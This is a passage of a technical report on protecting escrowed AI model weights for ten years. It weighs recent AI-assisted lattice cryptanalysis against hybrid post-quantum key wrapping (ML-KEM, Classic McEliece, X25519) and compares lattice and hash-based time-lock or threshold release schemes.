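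According to Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm takes about

*n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*)

steps, where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. If *k* stays fixed and *n* grows, the exponent contains only a constant times log *n*. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial time. It grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*, which is how cryptographers had expected the cost of attacking these lattices to grow.

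That shows how the number of operations grows with *n*, but not what it is at *n* = 256. If the exponent were exactly log₂ *n*, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, operations at *n* = 256, and ML-KEM would be in serious trouble. In fact the constant is much larger. The review group, which used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it needs, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM or ML-DSA. By comparison, Gidney and Ekerå's design for breaking RSA-2048 needs about 2.7 billion Toffoli gates and Gidney's 2025 design about 6.5 billion, both between 2^31 and 2^33.

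An algorithm can be a theoretical breakthrough and still be useless. Suppose, for example, that the best older attack takes 2^128 operations at *n* = 256, and that its exponent doubles whenever *n* doubles. Suppose the new attack takes only 2^1000 operations at *n* = 256, which is generous to the attacker, and that its exponent grows with the square of log *n*.

| Degree *n* | Older attack | New attack |
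|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1000 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1563 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2250 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2641 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3063 |

On these assumptions, the new attack becomes the better one when *n* is between 4,096 and 8,192, but neither attack is feasible at that size. The standards would never reach that range, because they add security by raising *k* and leave *n* at 256. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, makes the same point about FN-DSA, a third lattice standard, whose degree is 512 or 1,024. It adds that the most practical attacks still do not use the structure.

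The proof is probably sound. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published a version of the main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. A Lean proof shows that the conclusions follow from the definitions, and would probably have exposed an error like Chen's, but it doesn't show that the published algorithm is the best of its kind.

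Anthropic said it tried and failed to extend the method to widely used systems. It still calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The review group thinks it is reasonable to expect a better version of the attack soon. It is not yet known whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break real keys.

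### Better news for unstructured lattices

The new algorithm relies on the repetition in structured lattices, so it does not apply to plain learning with errors. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattice schemes. The review group calls this "meaningful evidence" in favour of unstructured schemes, which are slower and need larger keys.

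Still, the value of a failed search as evidence depends on how much effort went into it, and the review group has asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how hard they tried. Researchers are also pursuing a separate route to attacking unstructured lattices, through the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, a quantum computer must find a hidden difference from many samples, each a superposition of two numbers that differ by that amount. In 2025, Bai, Jangir and colleagues solved a variant in quasi-polynomial time for moduli that are powers of two (*A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*).

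*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) extends this approach to "smooth" moduli, which have only small prime factors. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the main result in July in conversation with the paper's author, who then checked and simplified it. The algorithm doesn't break learning with errors, because it needs a quasi-polynomial number of samples and the known conversion from learning with errors supplies only a polynomial number. A break would require an algorithm that needs fewer samples or a conversion that yields more. ML-KEM's modulus, 3,329, is also prime rather than smooth. But this line of work targets unstructured lattices, the alternative that Anthropic's papers make more attractive, so a depositor shouldn't treat their security as settled.

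### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result that OpenAI announced on 26 October may matter more for attacks without a quantum computer. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. In 1999 computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI says its system proved the hypothesis false by describing an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential.

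The evidence for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is strong but incomplete. OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and Lean accepted a version the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The checked version establishes a slightly weaker speed-up than the one claimed in the paper, but still enough to refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its model had reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Two of the hypothesis's originators and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading a review, and have warned that their involvement does not certify the proof. A limited search in early December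 found no verdict from the reviewers.

The review group already treats the hypothesis as refuted. In a footnote, it mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's proof. These run on ordinary computers in "slightly subexponential" time, meaning that the exponent in their running time grows a little more slowly than the size of the problem. The footnote doesn't estimate how much computation they would need to break ML-KEM at its real size, and the search found no other account of them. They probably don't threaten the standard in practice, since the group recommended continuing to adopt it. They still matter for an escrow because an attacker who could improve them would not have to wait for a quantum computer.

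The refutation doesn't directly threaten the AES layer. An attacker could write the search for a data key as a 3-SAT problem, but AES-256 has so many intermediate steps that the problem would have thousands of variables. If it had 10,000, even an algorithm that solved n-variable problems in only 2^(n/10) steps would need 2^1000 steps, compared with 2^256 for trying every key.

### The warnings of 2 December

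Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes the NSA as saying that this, alongside quantum computing, "presents a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." On the same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use.

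These statements differ in tone but don't contradict each other. A weakness could be serious for a few systems now, or for many systems later, without being immediate and widespread. The joint statement was a message to the public about the coming weeks. An escrow has to last ten years, so the NSA's warning is more relevant to it.

The discoveries remain secret. A US official said the NSA's warning was not about Anthropic's papers but would not say which companies had made the disclosures, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Neither coverage up to 3 December nor the advice that came with the warning identifies an affected algorithm. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies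 use. But none of those methods is approved for such networks, and the NSA didn't say that anyone had broken them. It did not change its recommendation of lattice-based standards.

A depositor therefore cannot tell whether the affected systems include one that an escrow would use, or whether the attack needs a quantum computer. Britain's government and Germany's cyber agency said on 3 December that they saw no immediate threat, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption*, but it is unclear how much of the attack either had seen.

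### Was the alarm excessive?

At least before the NSA spoke, much of the panic came from rumours rather than results. On 24 November the quantum-computing researcher Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard AI companies might have found a fast way to factor large numbers, though he didn't know how much to believe it. He later struck the comment out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), four days after his post an app developer posted a rumour that a company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same. Anthropic's papers turned out to have nothing to do with RSA.

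Critics blamed the companies' silence. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the papers early, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to the cryptocurrency news site The Block. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a company that serves the Solana blockchain, dismissed the research as a "nothingburger".

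The technical criticism of Anthropic's attack is sound, but most of it came before 2 December and cannot apply to discoveries the critics haven't seen. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was briefed on the secret findings and called them "a big deal". Cloudflare and other companies that urged haste have a commercial interest in the upgrade, while many of the sharpest critics work in cryptocurrency and lose money when people panic. The NSA has more to lose from a false alarm. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, said the agency's statement was "not business as usual".

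Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, agrees that the published attack has "galactic" constants, but says that "history points to large constants melting", which is a reason to take even this attack seriously. Earlier improvements in cryptanalysis give his view only limited support. Gidney's 2025 design cut the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 by a factor of at least 20, and Kim and Barbulescu's sieve cut the work needed to attack an older pairing curve by a factor of about 2^28. The new lattice attack would have to improve by a factor of more than 2^870 to reduce the work to 2^128.

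That comparison makes the attack look less threatening than it is, because the large constant is in the exponent. In the illustration above, the exponent at *n* = 256 is about 15.6 × (log₂ 256)², or 15.6 × 64. Reducing 15.6 to 2 would cut the work required from 2^1000 to 2^128. The real attack starts well above 2^1000 and would need a larger reduction, but one good idea could lower the exponent by hundreds. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the review group who helped design both standards, told Fortune that researchers may improve the attack but that the gap is still very large. He has a stake in the standards, but he also knows better than most people what it would take to break them.

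### What a ten-year depositor should infer

Between July and early December 2026, AI companies announced a serious attack on a candidate signature scheme, a refutation of a central hypothesis in computer science, a new quantum attack on structured lattices and at least one discovery too sensitive to publish. None of the published results breaks an encryption standard in use. Five months is also too short a period for projecting the rate of progress to 2036.

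It does weaken the usual argument from experience, that decades of study have found no good attack on lattices. A few hundred specialists did that work. If AI models can do many such years of work in one, learning with errors may receive more cryptanalysis during the escrow's term than in its whole history so far. Schemes that survive it will deserve more trust in 2036 than any scheme does now, which helps people who can wait or switch. Ryan advises current users of ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because standards bodies will need weeks or months to assess the results and users can change later. But the developer who seals the escrow in December 2026 has to choose a scheme before that assessment is finished, and can't change the encryption on any copy an attacker takes.

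A mathematical advance may also come with less warning than a new machine, because an attack that runs on ordinary computers needs none of the prototypes and roadmaps that precede a quantum computer. The absence of published attacks is weaker evidence of security than it used to be. Anthropic shared its findings with the government two weeks before publishing them, and the discoveries behind the NSA's warning are still secret. A hostile state with a similar result would have no reason to publish it.

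The review group warns against delaying the move from RSA and elliptic curves, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. It recommends the highest security level each application can support. For an escrow that means ML-KEM-1024, which adds only a few hundred bytes per wrapped key and has a higher rank, so the new attack should need even more resources against it. ML-KEM will more likely than not protect the wrapped key until 2036. But all its versions share the same algebraic structure, and a larger version might not withstand a new attack that exploits it, so the weights need a second defence based on different mathematics.

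## How should the data key be wrapped if no single assumption can be trusted?

The developer can wrap the data key so that an attacker has to break several unrelated schemes to recover it. Such a hybrid needs larger keys, but their size is negligible next to 2 TB of weights. The hard part is choosing schemes that are unlikely to fail together and combining them without adding a new weakness.

### What a key-encapsulation mechanism does

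ML-KEM and its main rivals are key-encapsulation mechanisms, or KEMs. *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* (Alagic, Barker and colleagues, 2025), written as guidance for NIST, describes the three steps of a KEM. First, a custodian generates a public key and a private key. The developer then runs an encapsulation algorithm on the public key to produce a random secret, usually 32 bytes long, and a ciphertext that hides it. Finally, the custodian uses the private key to decapsulate the ciphertext and recover the same secret.

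The developer derives a wrapping key from the KEM's shared secret and uses it with AES to encrypt the custodian's share of the data key. The KEM cannot carry the data key itself because the developer does not choose the secret.

A custodian with an RSA key can prove that it holds the private half by signing a message. Many KEM keys cannot sign, so the developer should send each custodian a trial ciphertext before sealing and check that the custodian recovers the right secret. Otherwise a custodian with a damaged private key might not find out until 2036.

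### Four candidates

The table shows four KEMs at their highest standard security level, with their status in early December 2026.

| Mechanism | Underlying problem | Studied since | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext (bytes) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-1024 | Learning with errors, structured | 2005; structured forms from 2010 | 1,568 | 1,568 | NIST standard since 2024; ISO standard |
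| FrodoKEM-1344 | Learning with errors, unstructured | 2005 | 21,520 | 21,696 | ISO standard |
| HQC-5 | Decoding a structured random code | About 2016 in this form | About 7,200 | About 14,400 | Selected by NIST in 2025; not yet a standard |
| Classic McEliece (largest version) | Decoding a disguised code | 1978 | 1,357,824 | 208 | ISO standard |

FrodoKEM uses a full table of random coefficients, whereas ML-KEM builds its table by repeating a short list. FrodoKEM's keys are therefore about fourteen times as long, and the November attack on structured lattices does not apply to it. A practical attack on learning with errors in general would probably break both mechanisms, so combining them would protect mainly against attacks that exploit ML-KEM's repeated structure.

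Classic McEliece and HQC rely on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to data so that a receiver can repair a limited number of flipped bits. Quantum Computing Report's *Post-Quantum's Classic McEliece Achieves Global ISO Standardization* (2026) traces Classic McEliece to Robert McEliece's 1978 design. In the largest version of Classic McEliece, the custodian picks a secret code that can repair 128 errors among 8,192 bits, then publishes a table of 1,664 by 6,528 bits that describes the code but hides the quick way to decode it. To encapsulate, the developer picks 128 of the 8,192 positions at random and uses the table to compress that pattern into a 1,664-bit ciphertext. The developer then hashes the pattern together with the ciphertext to get the secret. The custodian can recover the positions with its private decoding method, while an attacker has to find them in what looks like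 a random code.

The scheme fails if someone finds a much faster way to decode random codes or uncovers the structure hidden in the public key. In 48 years, attacks have forced users to choose larger keys, but no known attack makes the large versions practical to break.

HQC has a much shorter public key because each row of its table is a shifted copy of the one above. That saving matters little to an escrow, and HQC is less settled. Its designers revised the specification in August 2025, and *Update of HQC* (HQC Team, 2025) cites a reported flaw in its resistance to attackers who submit ciphertexts they made themselves. NIST selected HQC in March 2025 and planned to publish a draft standard about a year later and a final one in 2027. NIST's news list shows no draft as of 27 October 2026.

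Classic McEliece is the better code-based choice for the escrow, although NIST did not select it. ISO standardised it in June 2026, according to Josefsson's *Classic McEliece* (2026). The same amendment includes FrodoKEM (ISO, 2026) and, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry, ML-KEM. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Update of BSI Technical Guideline* objected that FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece would not be viable until someone published them without a paywall. Josefsson's document partly resolves this for Classic McEliece because it is a free transcription of ISO's draft text. The developer should store such a specification and source code with the deposit, because someone may have to rebuild the software in 2036.

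Large keys are a problem on the web because each new connection normally uses a fresh one. A site with a million new connections a day would receive about 1.4 TB of McEliece public keys, compared with 1.6 GB for ML-KEM-1024. Even an ML-KEM-1024 public key is too large for the opening messages of IKEv2, a protocol that sets up encrypted network links, according to the NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024).

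The escrow needs only nine McEliece keys, one per custodian. They total 12.2 MB, or about 0.0006 per cent of the size of the weights. Sending all nine takes a tenth of a second at one gigabit per second.

### Combining three mechanisms

In the worked example, each custodian generates three key pairs: one for ML-KEM-1024, one for Classic McEliece and one for X25519, a widely used elliptic-curve form of Diffie-Hellman. The developer encapsulates to the three public keys *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃. This gives three secrets, *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃, and three ciphertexts, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃. The wrapping key is

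*W* = *H*(*k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃, label).

*H* is a hash function such as SHA3-256, which turns any input into 256 bits that look random, and the label identifies the exact combination of schemes. The developer encrypts the custodian's share under *W*, stores the three ciphertexts with the encrypted share, and destroys *W* and the secrets. In 2036 the custodian decapsulates all three ciphertexts and recomputes *W*. The ciphertexts and encrypted shares for all nine custodians take up about 17 kilobytes, compared with 3.5 kilobytes for RSA.

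Alagic and colleagues give this recipe for two KEMs and say it extends to more. NIST approves this kind of combination if at least one secret comes from an approved method, such as ML-KEM.

If attackers can break both ML-KEM and X25519 by 2034, they will know every input to *H* except *k*₂, a random 256-bit number. A good hash function reveals nothing about its output to someone who lacks part of the input, so the attackers would have to guess *k*₂, which is about as hard as guessing the AES-256 data key. The same reasoning applies if *k*₁ or *k*₃ is the only secret left. It assumes that *H* behaves like a random function, which nobody can prove of a real hash function, but the AES layer already requires similar trust.

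How much the hybrid reduces the risk depends on how likely its parts are to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that ML-KEM-1024 has a 10 per cent chance of being broken by 2036 and Classic McEliece has a 5 per cent chance. If the two breaks are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 per cent. If any discovery that broke Classic McEliece would also break ML-KEM, the chance of both is 5 per cent. The chance is probably somewhere in between, because lattices and codes need different attacks but the same AI models can work on both.

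X25519 protects against mistakes in the newer post-quantum software, which has had much less use, but it adds no protection against a quantum computer. If someone found in 2028 that the software for both post-quantum mechanisms had leaked their secrets, X25519 would keep a harvested copy unreadable until a quantum computer could break it. X25519 adds 64 bytes per custodian.

A developer who distrusts structured lattices could replace ML-KEM with FrodoKEM, or add FrodoKEM as a fourth mechanism for less than 400 kilobytes in total. IETF's *Hybrid KEM in the IKEv2* (2025) similarly proposes FrodoKEM for a framework that allows up to seven additional key exchanges, with financial services among the possible users. But each added mechanism requires more code and another private key for every custodian to keep, and a custodian that loses any one of its private keys can no longer open its share.

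### How a careless combination fails

A developer worried about lost keys might wrap each share separately under every mechanism, so that any one mechanism could open it, but an attacker would then need to break only the weakest.

Hashing only the secrets, as *H*(*k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃), is a less obvious mistake. It is good enough against an attacker who only has a copy, but during the ten years custodians may run drills in which they unwrap test packages. Suppose Classic McEliece still holds, but ML-KEM is so badly broken that an attacker can change *c*₁ into a different ciphertext that yields the same *k*₁. The attacker could then submit the altered package as a test. A custodian that refuses to unwrap the real package early might accept this one because it looks different, and any leak of the resulting key would expose the real *W*. If the hash also included the ciphertexts, the altered package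 would give an unrelated key.

Some hybrids can safely leave a ciphertext out of the hash because their designers checked that particular pair of schemes. X-Wing, which combines ML-KEM with X25519, hashes the X25519 ciphertext but not the ML-KEM one, as the formula in *Thoughts on FIPS-certifiability of X-Wing hybrid ML-KEM + X25519* shows. A developer who copied this formula and swapped in Classic McEliece could not assume that the security proof still held. IETF's *Composite ML-KEM* (2025) warns against reusing its construction for other combinations.

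The program must also mark where each input to the hash ends. Otherwise, "12" followed by "3" would produce the same hash as "1" followed by "23". The deposit should include all the public keys, because *W* depends on them and a custodian that kept only its private keys might be unable to compute *W* in 2036.

### The dispute over hybrids

Government agencies disagree about whether hybrids are worthwhile. The NSA requires ML-KEM-1024 for key establishment on US national security systems and says it has enough confidence in the algorithm not to require a hybrid. *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for Certificates*, by the NSA's Jenkins (July 2026), allows only ML-KEM-1024 keys for key establishment in certificates for those systems. In *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, Stern (March 2026), also of the NSA, said the agency expected no major changes to its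 list of algorithms during the transition.

Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, recommends ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece, and advises combining them with a classical scheme, according to slides from the security company cryptovision (2025). Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC* lists such hybrids as mandatory under German and EU guidance, but not in the United States or Britain. The Netherlands recommends the same three mechanisms in hybrid form for encrypted web connections, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* (2026). In November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group encouraged hybrids built on different mathematical foundations and urged NIST to standardise more diverse schemes, even if they are less efficient.

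The NSA objects to hybrids on practical grounds. Everyone on a network has to support the same algorithms and the same way of combining them, and users have to migrate again when they drop the classical part. Hybrids also need more code, and the NSA points out that more security products fail through errors in implementation or configuration than through broken algorithms. Discussing the November results, Ryan similarly warns that people who rush to change keys or algorithms run a greater risk of exposing their data by mistake.

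For an escrow, the first two objections matter little. The developer and nine custodians need to agree on a format only once, and no later migration can change a harvested copy. Stern (2025), in *CNSA 2.0 and the Future of Security*, also argued that a hybrid is no more quantum-resistant than its post-quantum scheme alone. That is true when ML-KEM is combined with an elliptic curve, but not with Classic McEliece.

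The concern about bugs is more serious. *Hybrid PQ/T Key Encapsulation Mechanisms* (Connolly, Barnes and Grubbs, 2026) defines general constructions for pairing a post-quantum scheme with a traditional one, but the escrow needs to join two post-quantum schemes, so its developer would probably have to commission some of the code. That code would be short and run rarely, and two teams could write it independently and compare results before the sealing. Jenkins also acknowledges in the profile that the NSA's suite "will not be appropriate for all use cases" and encourages data owners to assess their own risks. For a ten-year escrow, the hybrid is the better choice.

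### Faults that a hybrid leaves in place

A hybrid protects the data key only after the developer has generated it. If the computer that seals the escrow has a poor source of random numbers, an attacker can recover the key without breaking the wrapping. For example, if a faulty generator can start in only 2^40 states, an attacker who tests a billion states per second can go through them all in about 18 minutes, reproducing the data key from each and trying it on the first segment of the weights.

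Faulty key generation has passed security certification before. In 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in widely used, certified security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. To save time, the chips' software picked RSA primes from a small and recognisable set. An attacker could compute the private key for a 2,048-bit public key using computing that cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Estonia had to block the certificates on some 760,000 identity cards. A hybrid would have helped if its other keys had come from sound software, but not if the same flaw had affected them all.

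The developer can reduce this risk by hashing together random numbers from several devices made by different manufacturers, so the result is unpredictable as long as at least one device works. Each custodian should do the same for its own keys.

Shared software is a similar weakness. If one program library handles all three mechanisms, a bug that exposes its memory can reveal all three secrets, so using separate libraries helps. Malicious software on the sealing computer could also copy the data key or the unencrypted weights before any wrapping takes place. Guarding against this calls for a computer that has never been connected to a network and that the developer destroys after the sealing.

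### When the developer can hand the key over

An escrow may not need public-key encryption, because the developer knows all nine custodians before the sealing and each needs only a 32-byte share of the data key. The developer could deliver the shares by hand, on paper or on a secure device. Attackers would then have no wrapped key to harvest, and anyone who copied the 2 TB of encrypted weights would have to break AES-256. A government that controlled one custodian could not unwrap the other shares either.

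The NSA considers pre-shared secret keys, if used according to the standards, a better near-term defence than unvalidated post-quantum algorithms. It also says that such keys are generally limited to specialised uses because they are difficult to manage. A network of 1,000 devices would need 499,500 keys for every pair to share one, but an escrow needs nine.

Storing a hand-delivered share is not much harder than storing a private key, which each custodian would otherwise have to guard for the same ten years. The main new risk is that a courier copies the share in transit. The developer can send a random number with one courier and the share masked by that number with another, so that neither courier alone learns anything about the share.

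Physical delivery protects the escrow only if the shares stay off networks. If a custodian e-mails an RSA-encrypted backup of its share to a second office, it exposes the share to the interception that the courier was meant to prevent. The courier does not have to visit for every deposit, because a 256-bit AES key delivered once can wrap that custodian's share for every later model. But anyone who steals that key can open all of those shares.

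The developer can send shares under the hybrid to any custodians who can't be visited or who join later, and deliver the rest by hand. As long as no more than four of the nine shares ever travel under public-key encryption, an attacker who breaks every mechanism in the hybrid will still be at least one share short.

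## Can release at a set date be built without quantum-vulnerable assumptions?

Yes, but every version that a developer could deploy in December 2026 has a drawback. Either the custodians control the release date, or the beneficiary must run a computation for ten years. A post-quantum replacement for tlock would publish a decryption key for each date on schedule, but so far it exists only as algorithms and parameter tables, and no network runs it.

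### A time-lock puzzle from lattices

The puzzle of Rivest, Shamir and Wagner fails because anyone who factors its modulus can skip the squarings. A puzzle can instead require the solver to hash a random number, hash the result, and repeat this *T* times. Nobody knows how to skip these steps, even with a quantum computer. However, the developer can't skip them either, so preparing the puzzle seems to take as long as solving it.

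Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang (2025) announced a puzzle that avoids this problem. It contains a program that applies a slow function *T* times and then outputs the data key. The developer disguises the program with a randomized encoding, which lets anyone run it but reveals only the final output. Because every step is the same, the developer does not have to disguise each one separately, and the work of disguising the program grows with the square root of *T*, or only with log *T* after a one-time setup that involves no secrets. For a ten-year delay of 3.2 × 10^14 steps, the square root is about 18 million and the base-2 logarithm is about 48, though both figures leave out a factor that depends on the security level and may be large.

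The disguise relies on a variant of learning with errors in which the secret numbers are small and the public data include an encryption of the secret under itself. No known attack exploits this, but nobody has proved that the variant is as hard as ordinary learning with errors.

The puzzle also needs a function whose steps must run one after another. Russell Lai and Giulio Malavolta proposed a lattice-based candidate in 2023, but Peikert and Tang broke the assumption behind it in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*. The 2025 puzzle works with any sequential function, so an ordinary hash would do instead.

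A limited search found no implementation. Even a working one would set the delay imprecisely, because the solver has to compute on disguised data, and each step takes longer than the plain step the guarantee is based on. If the disguise made every step a hundred times slower, a puzzle guaranteed to last at least ten years could take an honest beneficiary a thousand years.

### A puzzle that could be built today

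An escrow developer may not need the efficiency of lattices. In 2011 Mohammad Mahmoody, Tal Moran and Salil Vadhan described a puzzle that uses only a hash function and lets its creator do the work in parallel.

For a ten-year delay, the developer could pick 3,653 random starting numbers and run a day-long chain of repeated hashes from each, using a separate processor core for every chain. The developer would use each chain's result to encrypt the next chain's starting number, and the last result to encrypt the data key. The developer can run the chains in parallel and finish in a day, but a solver has to run them in order, which takes ten years at the same speed. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, the sealing costs about $4,400, a trivial amount compared with the cost of training the model.

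As with the older puzzle, the beneficiary would have to keep a machine running for the whole term. If the beneficiary moved the calculation to a chip twice as fast after four years, the remaining six years of work would take three, and the weights would open at the end of 2033. A supplier could prevent this by doubling the length of the chains, but a beneficiary whose chips never improved would then wait until the end of 2046.

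Neither puzzle's delay can be adjusted in response to events. If the supplier left the market in 2029, the beneficiary would still have years of hashing left to do.

### Date keys from a lattice

With identity-based encryption, a network publishes the decryption key when the date arrives, so no one has to do the long computation. In 2023 Gailly and colleagues wrote that one open problem for tlock was how little research existed on post-quantum versions of this encryption. Researchers have since worked out how a group of custodians could run a post-quantum version.

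The custodians publish a table of numbers *A* and a list of numbers *t*. A hash function *H* turns the date ρ into another table, and placing the two side by side gives the table for that date, *A*ρ = [*A* | *H*(ρ)]. The decryption key for the date is a list *z* of small numbers that satisfies

*A*ρ*z* = *t* (mod *q*).

Solutions made of large numbers are easy to find with ordinary algebra, but finding a small one is a hard lattice problem unless the solver knows a secret called a trapdoor for *A*. The trapdoor replaces tlock's master secret, and *z* replaces the network's signature on the round number.

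To lock one bit *m*, the developer picks a random *r* and small errors *f* and *f*′, and publishes

*u* = *rA*ρ + *f*

*v* = *rt* + *f*′ + (*q*/2)*m*.

Once the custodians release *z*, anyone can compute

*v* − *uz* = *f*′ − *fz* + (*q*/2)*m*,

because *rA*ρ*z* equals *rt* and cancels. The errors and *z* are small, so the result is close to 0 if the bit is 0 and close to *q*/2 if it is 1. The scheme uses no pairing and no discrete logarithm.

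Sharing the trapdoor among custodians is harder than sharing tlock's master secret. A single authority computes *z* using random sampling that keeps *z* from revealing the trapdoor. *A Lattice-Based IND-CCA Threshold KEM from the BCHK+ Transform* (Lapiha and Prest) calls this sampling notoriously difficult to distribute. In its scheme, each custodian instead hides their contribution under a large random mask.

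Because of the masks, repeating a ceremony produces a different *z* for the same date. In some simpler lattice schemes, subtracting one of these keys from the other helps an attacker recover the master secret. Lapiha and Prest chose a design in which the difference compromises only that date, so custodians whose ceremony was interrupted in 2036 could safely run it again.

Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues (2026), in *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB*, made the scheme much smaller. Releasing a key takes three rounds of messages, in which each custodian commits to a masked value, reveals it, and sends a response computed from its mask and its share of the trapdoor. The responses add up to *z*. In the earlier scheme, a custodian could make the release fail by sending an invalid response in the last round, and no one could tell who had done it. The new scheme lets the other custodians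 check each response.

The scheme's public keys and ciphertexts are small enough for an escrow. In a talk in May, Boudgoust gave the public key as 8.2 KiB and the ciphertext as 30.4 KiB at 128 bits of security, or 16.5 and 61.7 KiB at 256 bits, with up to 44 custodians. These are corrected figures, because the parameters first submitted for publication did not provide the claimed security. That error is a reason to let other researchers examine the scheme before entrusting weights to it.

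Each released key leaks a little information about the trapdoor, so the parameters allow only a limited number of releases. With checking, the 128-bit version allows 2^25, or about 34 million. A network that released a key every three seconds, as drand does, would use them up in just over three years. Releasing one key a day would use only 3,653 in ten years.

### What is missing from the lattice scheme

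In the published scheme, a trusted dealer creates the trapdoor and hands out the shares. Anyone who kept a copy of the trapdoor could compute the key for every future date. The developer already has the weights, so this is acceptable if the developer is the dealer and the network serves only the developer's own escrow. It would not be acceptable in a public network like drand.

The security proof also assumes that the attacker chooses its target date and the custodians it will corrupt before the system starts. An escrow fixes the date in advance, but an attacker with ten years can watch the custodians before deciding whom to bribe. The scheme relies on structured lattices too, so it would not provide the second mathematical foundation the weights need.

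*Amber* (Lapiha, 2026) previewed an improved version in January, which the team plans to enter in NIST's call for threshold schemes. The first round of previews drew 26 proposals from 23 teams, according to NIST. Full entries must include a reference implementation (*Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, 2026). They were planned for October, but NIST did not expect to publish the template for them until that month. A reviewed and tested scheme is therefore unlikely to exist by the sealing date.

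Lattice versions of identity-based encryption with a single authority are slightly more developed. In *New Post-Quantum IBE leveraging maturity, efficiency and security of standard schemes*, Cam (2025) builds one largely from components of ML-KEM and ML-DSA so programmers can reuse tested code. Cam still describes lattice schemes of this type as interesting theoretical constructions, because researchers have put less effort into assessing their security and protecting them from physical attacks.

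Nine custodians could avoid a shared trapdoor by each running such a scheme and locking one share of the data key to the date. But an escrow with one known date doesn't need identity-based encryption. Each custodian can generate an ordinary post-quantum key pair, label it "31 December 2036", and publish the private key on that day.

### Delay encryption and witness encryption

Delay encryption, which Jeffrey Burdges and Luca De Feo proposed in 2021, replaces tlock's master secret with a long chain of isogenies (maps between elliptic curves). Anyone can derive the key for a session by working through the chain one map at a time, and one such computation opens every message locked to that session. Custodians would not need to release a key, but the scheme still uses a pairing. An attacker with a quantum computer could take the point *rG* from the ciphertext, find *r*, and compute the mask as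 the sender did, without working through the chain.

Witness encryption would let the developer lock the data key to a statement, so that anyone with a proof of the statement could recover the key. The statement might be that a public blockchain has grown by a certain number of blocks. The blockchain would then serve as a clock, and nobody would have to guard a release key. No practical scheme supports such general statements. The efficient versions mostly restrict the statement to "these parties have signed this message" and use pairings, much like tlock. Lattice versions rely on newer assumptions, and cryptographers have found counterexamples to some forms of those assumptions. An attacker with enough computing power might also defeat a blockchain clock by producing the required blocks in private.

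### Leaving the date to the custodians

The oldest approach is to give the key to someone trustworthy and ask them to hold it until the release date. Gailly and colleagues trace it to Tim May's 1993 message to the Cypherpunks mailing list. In the example, the developer splits the data key into nine shares, delivers them by hand or under the hybrid wrapping, and has each custodian promise to publish its share on 31 December 2036.

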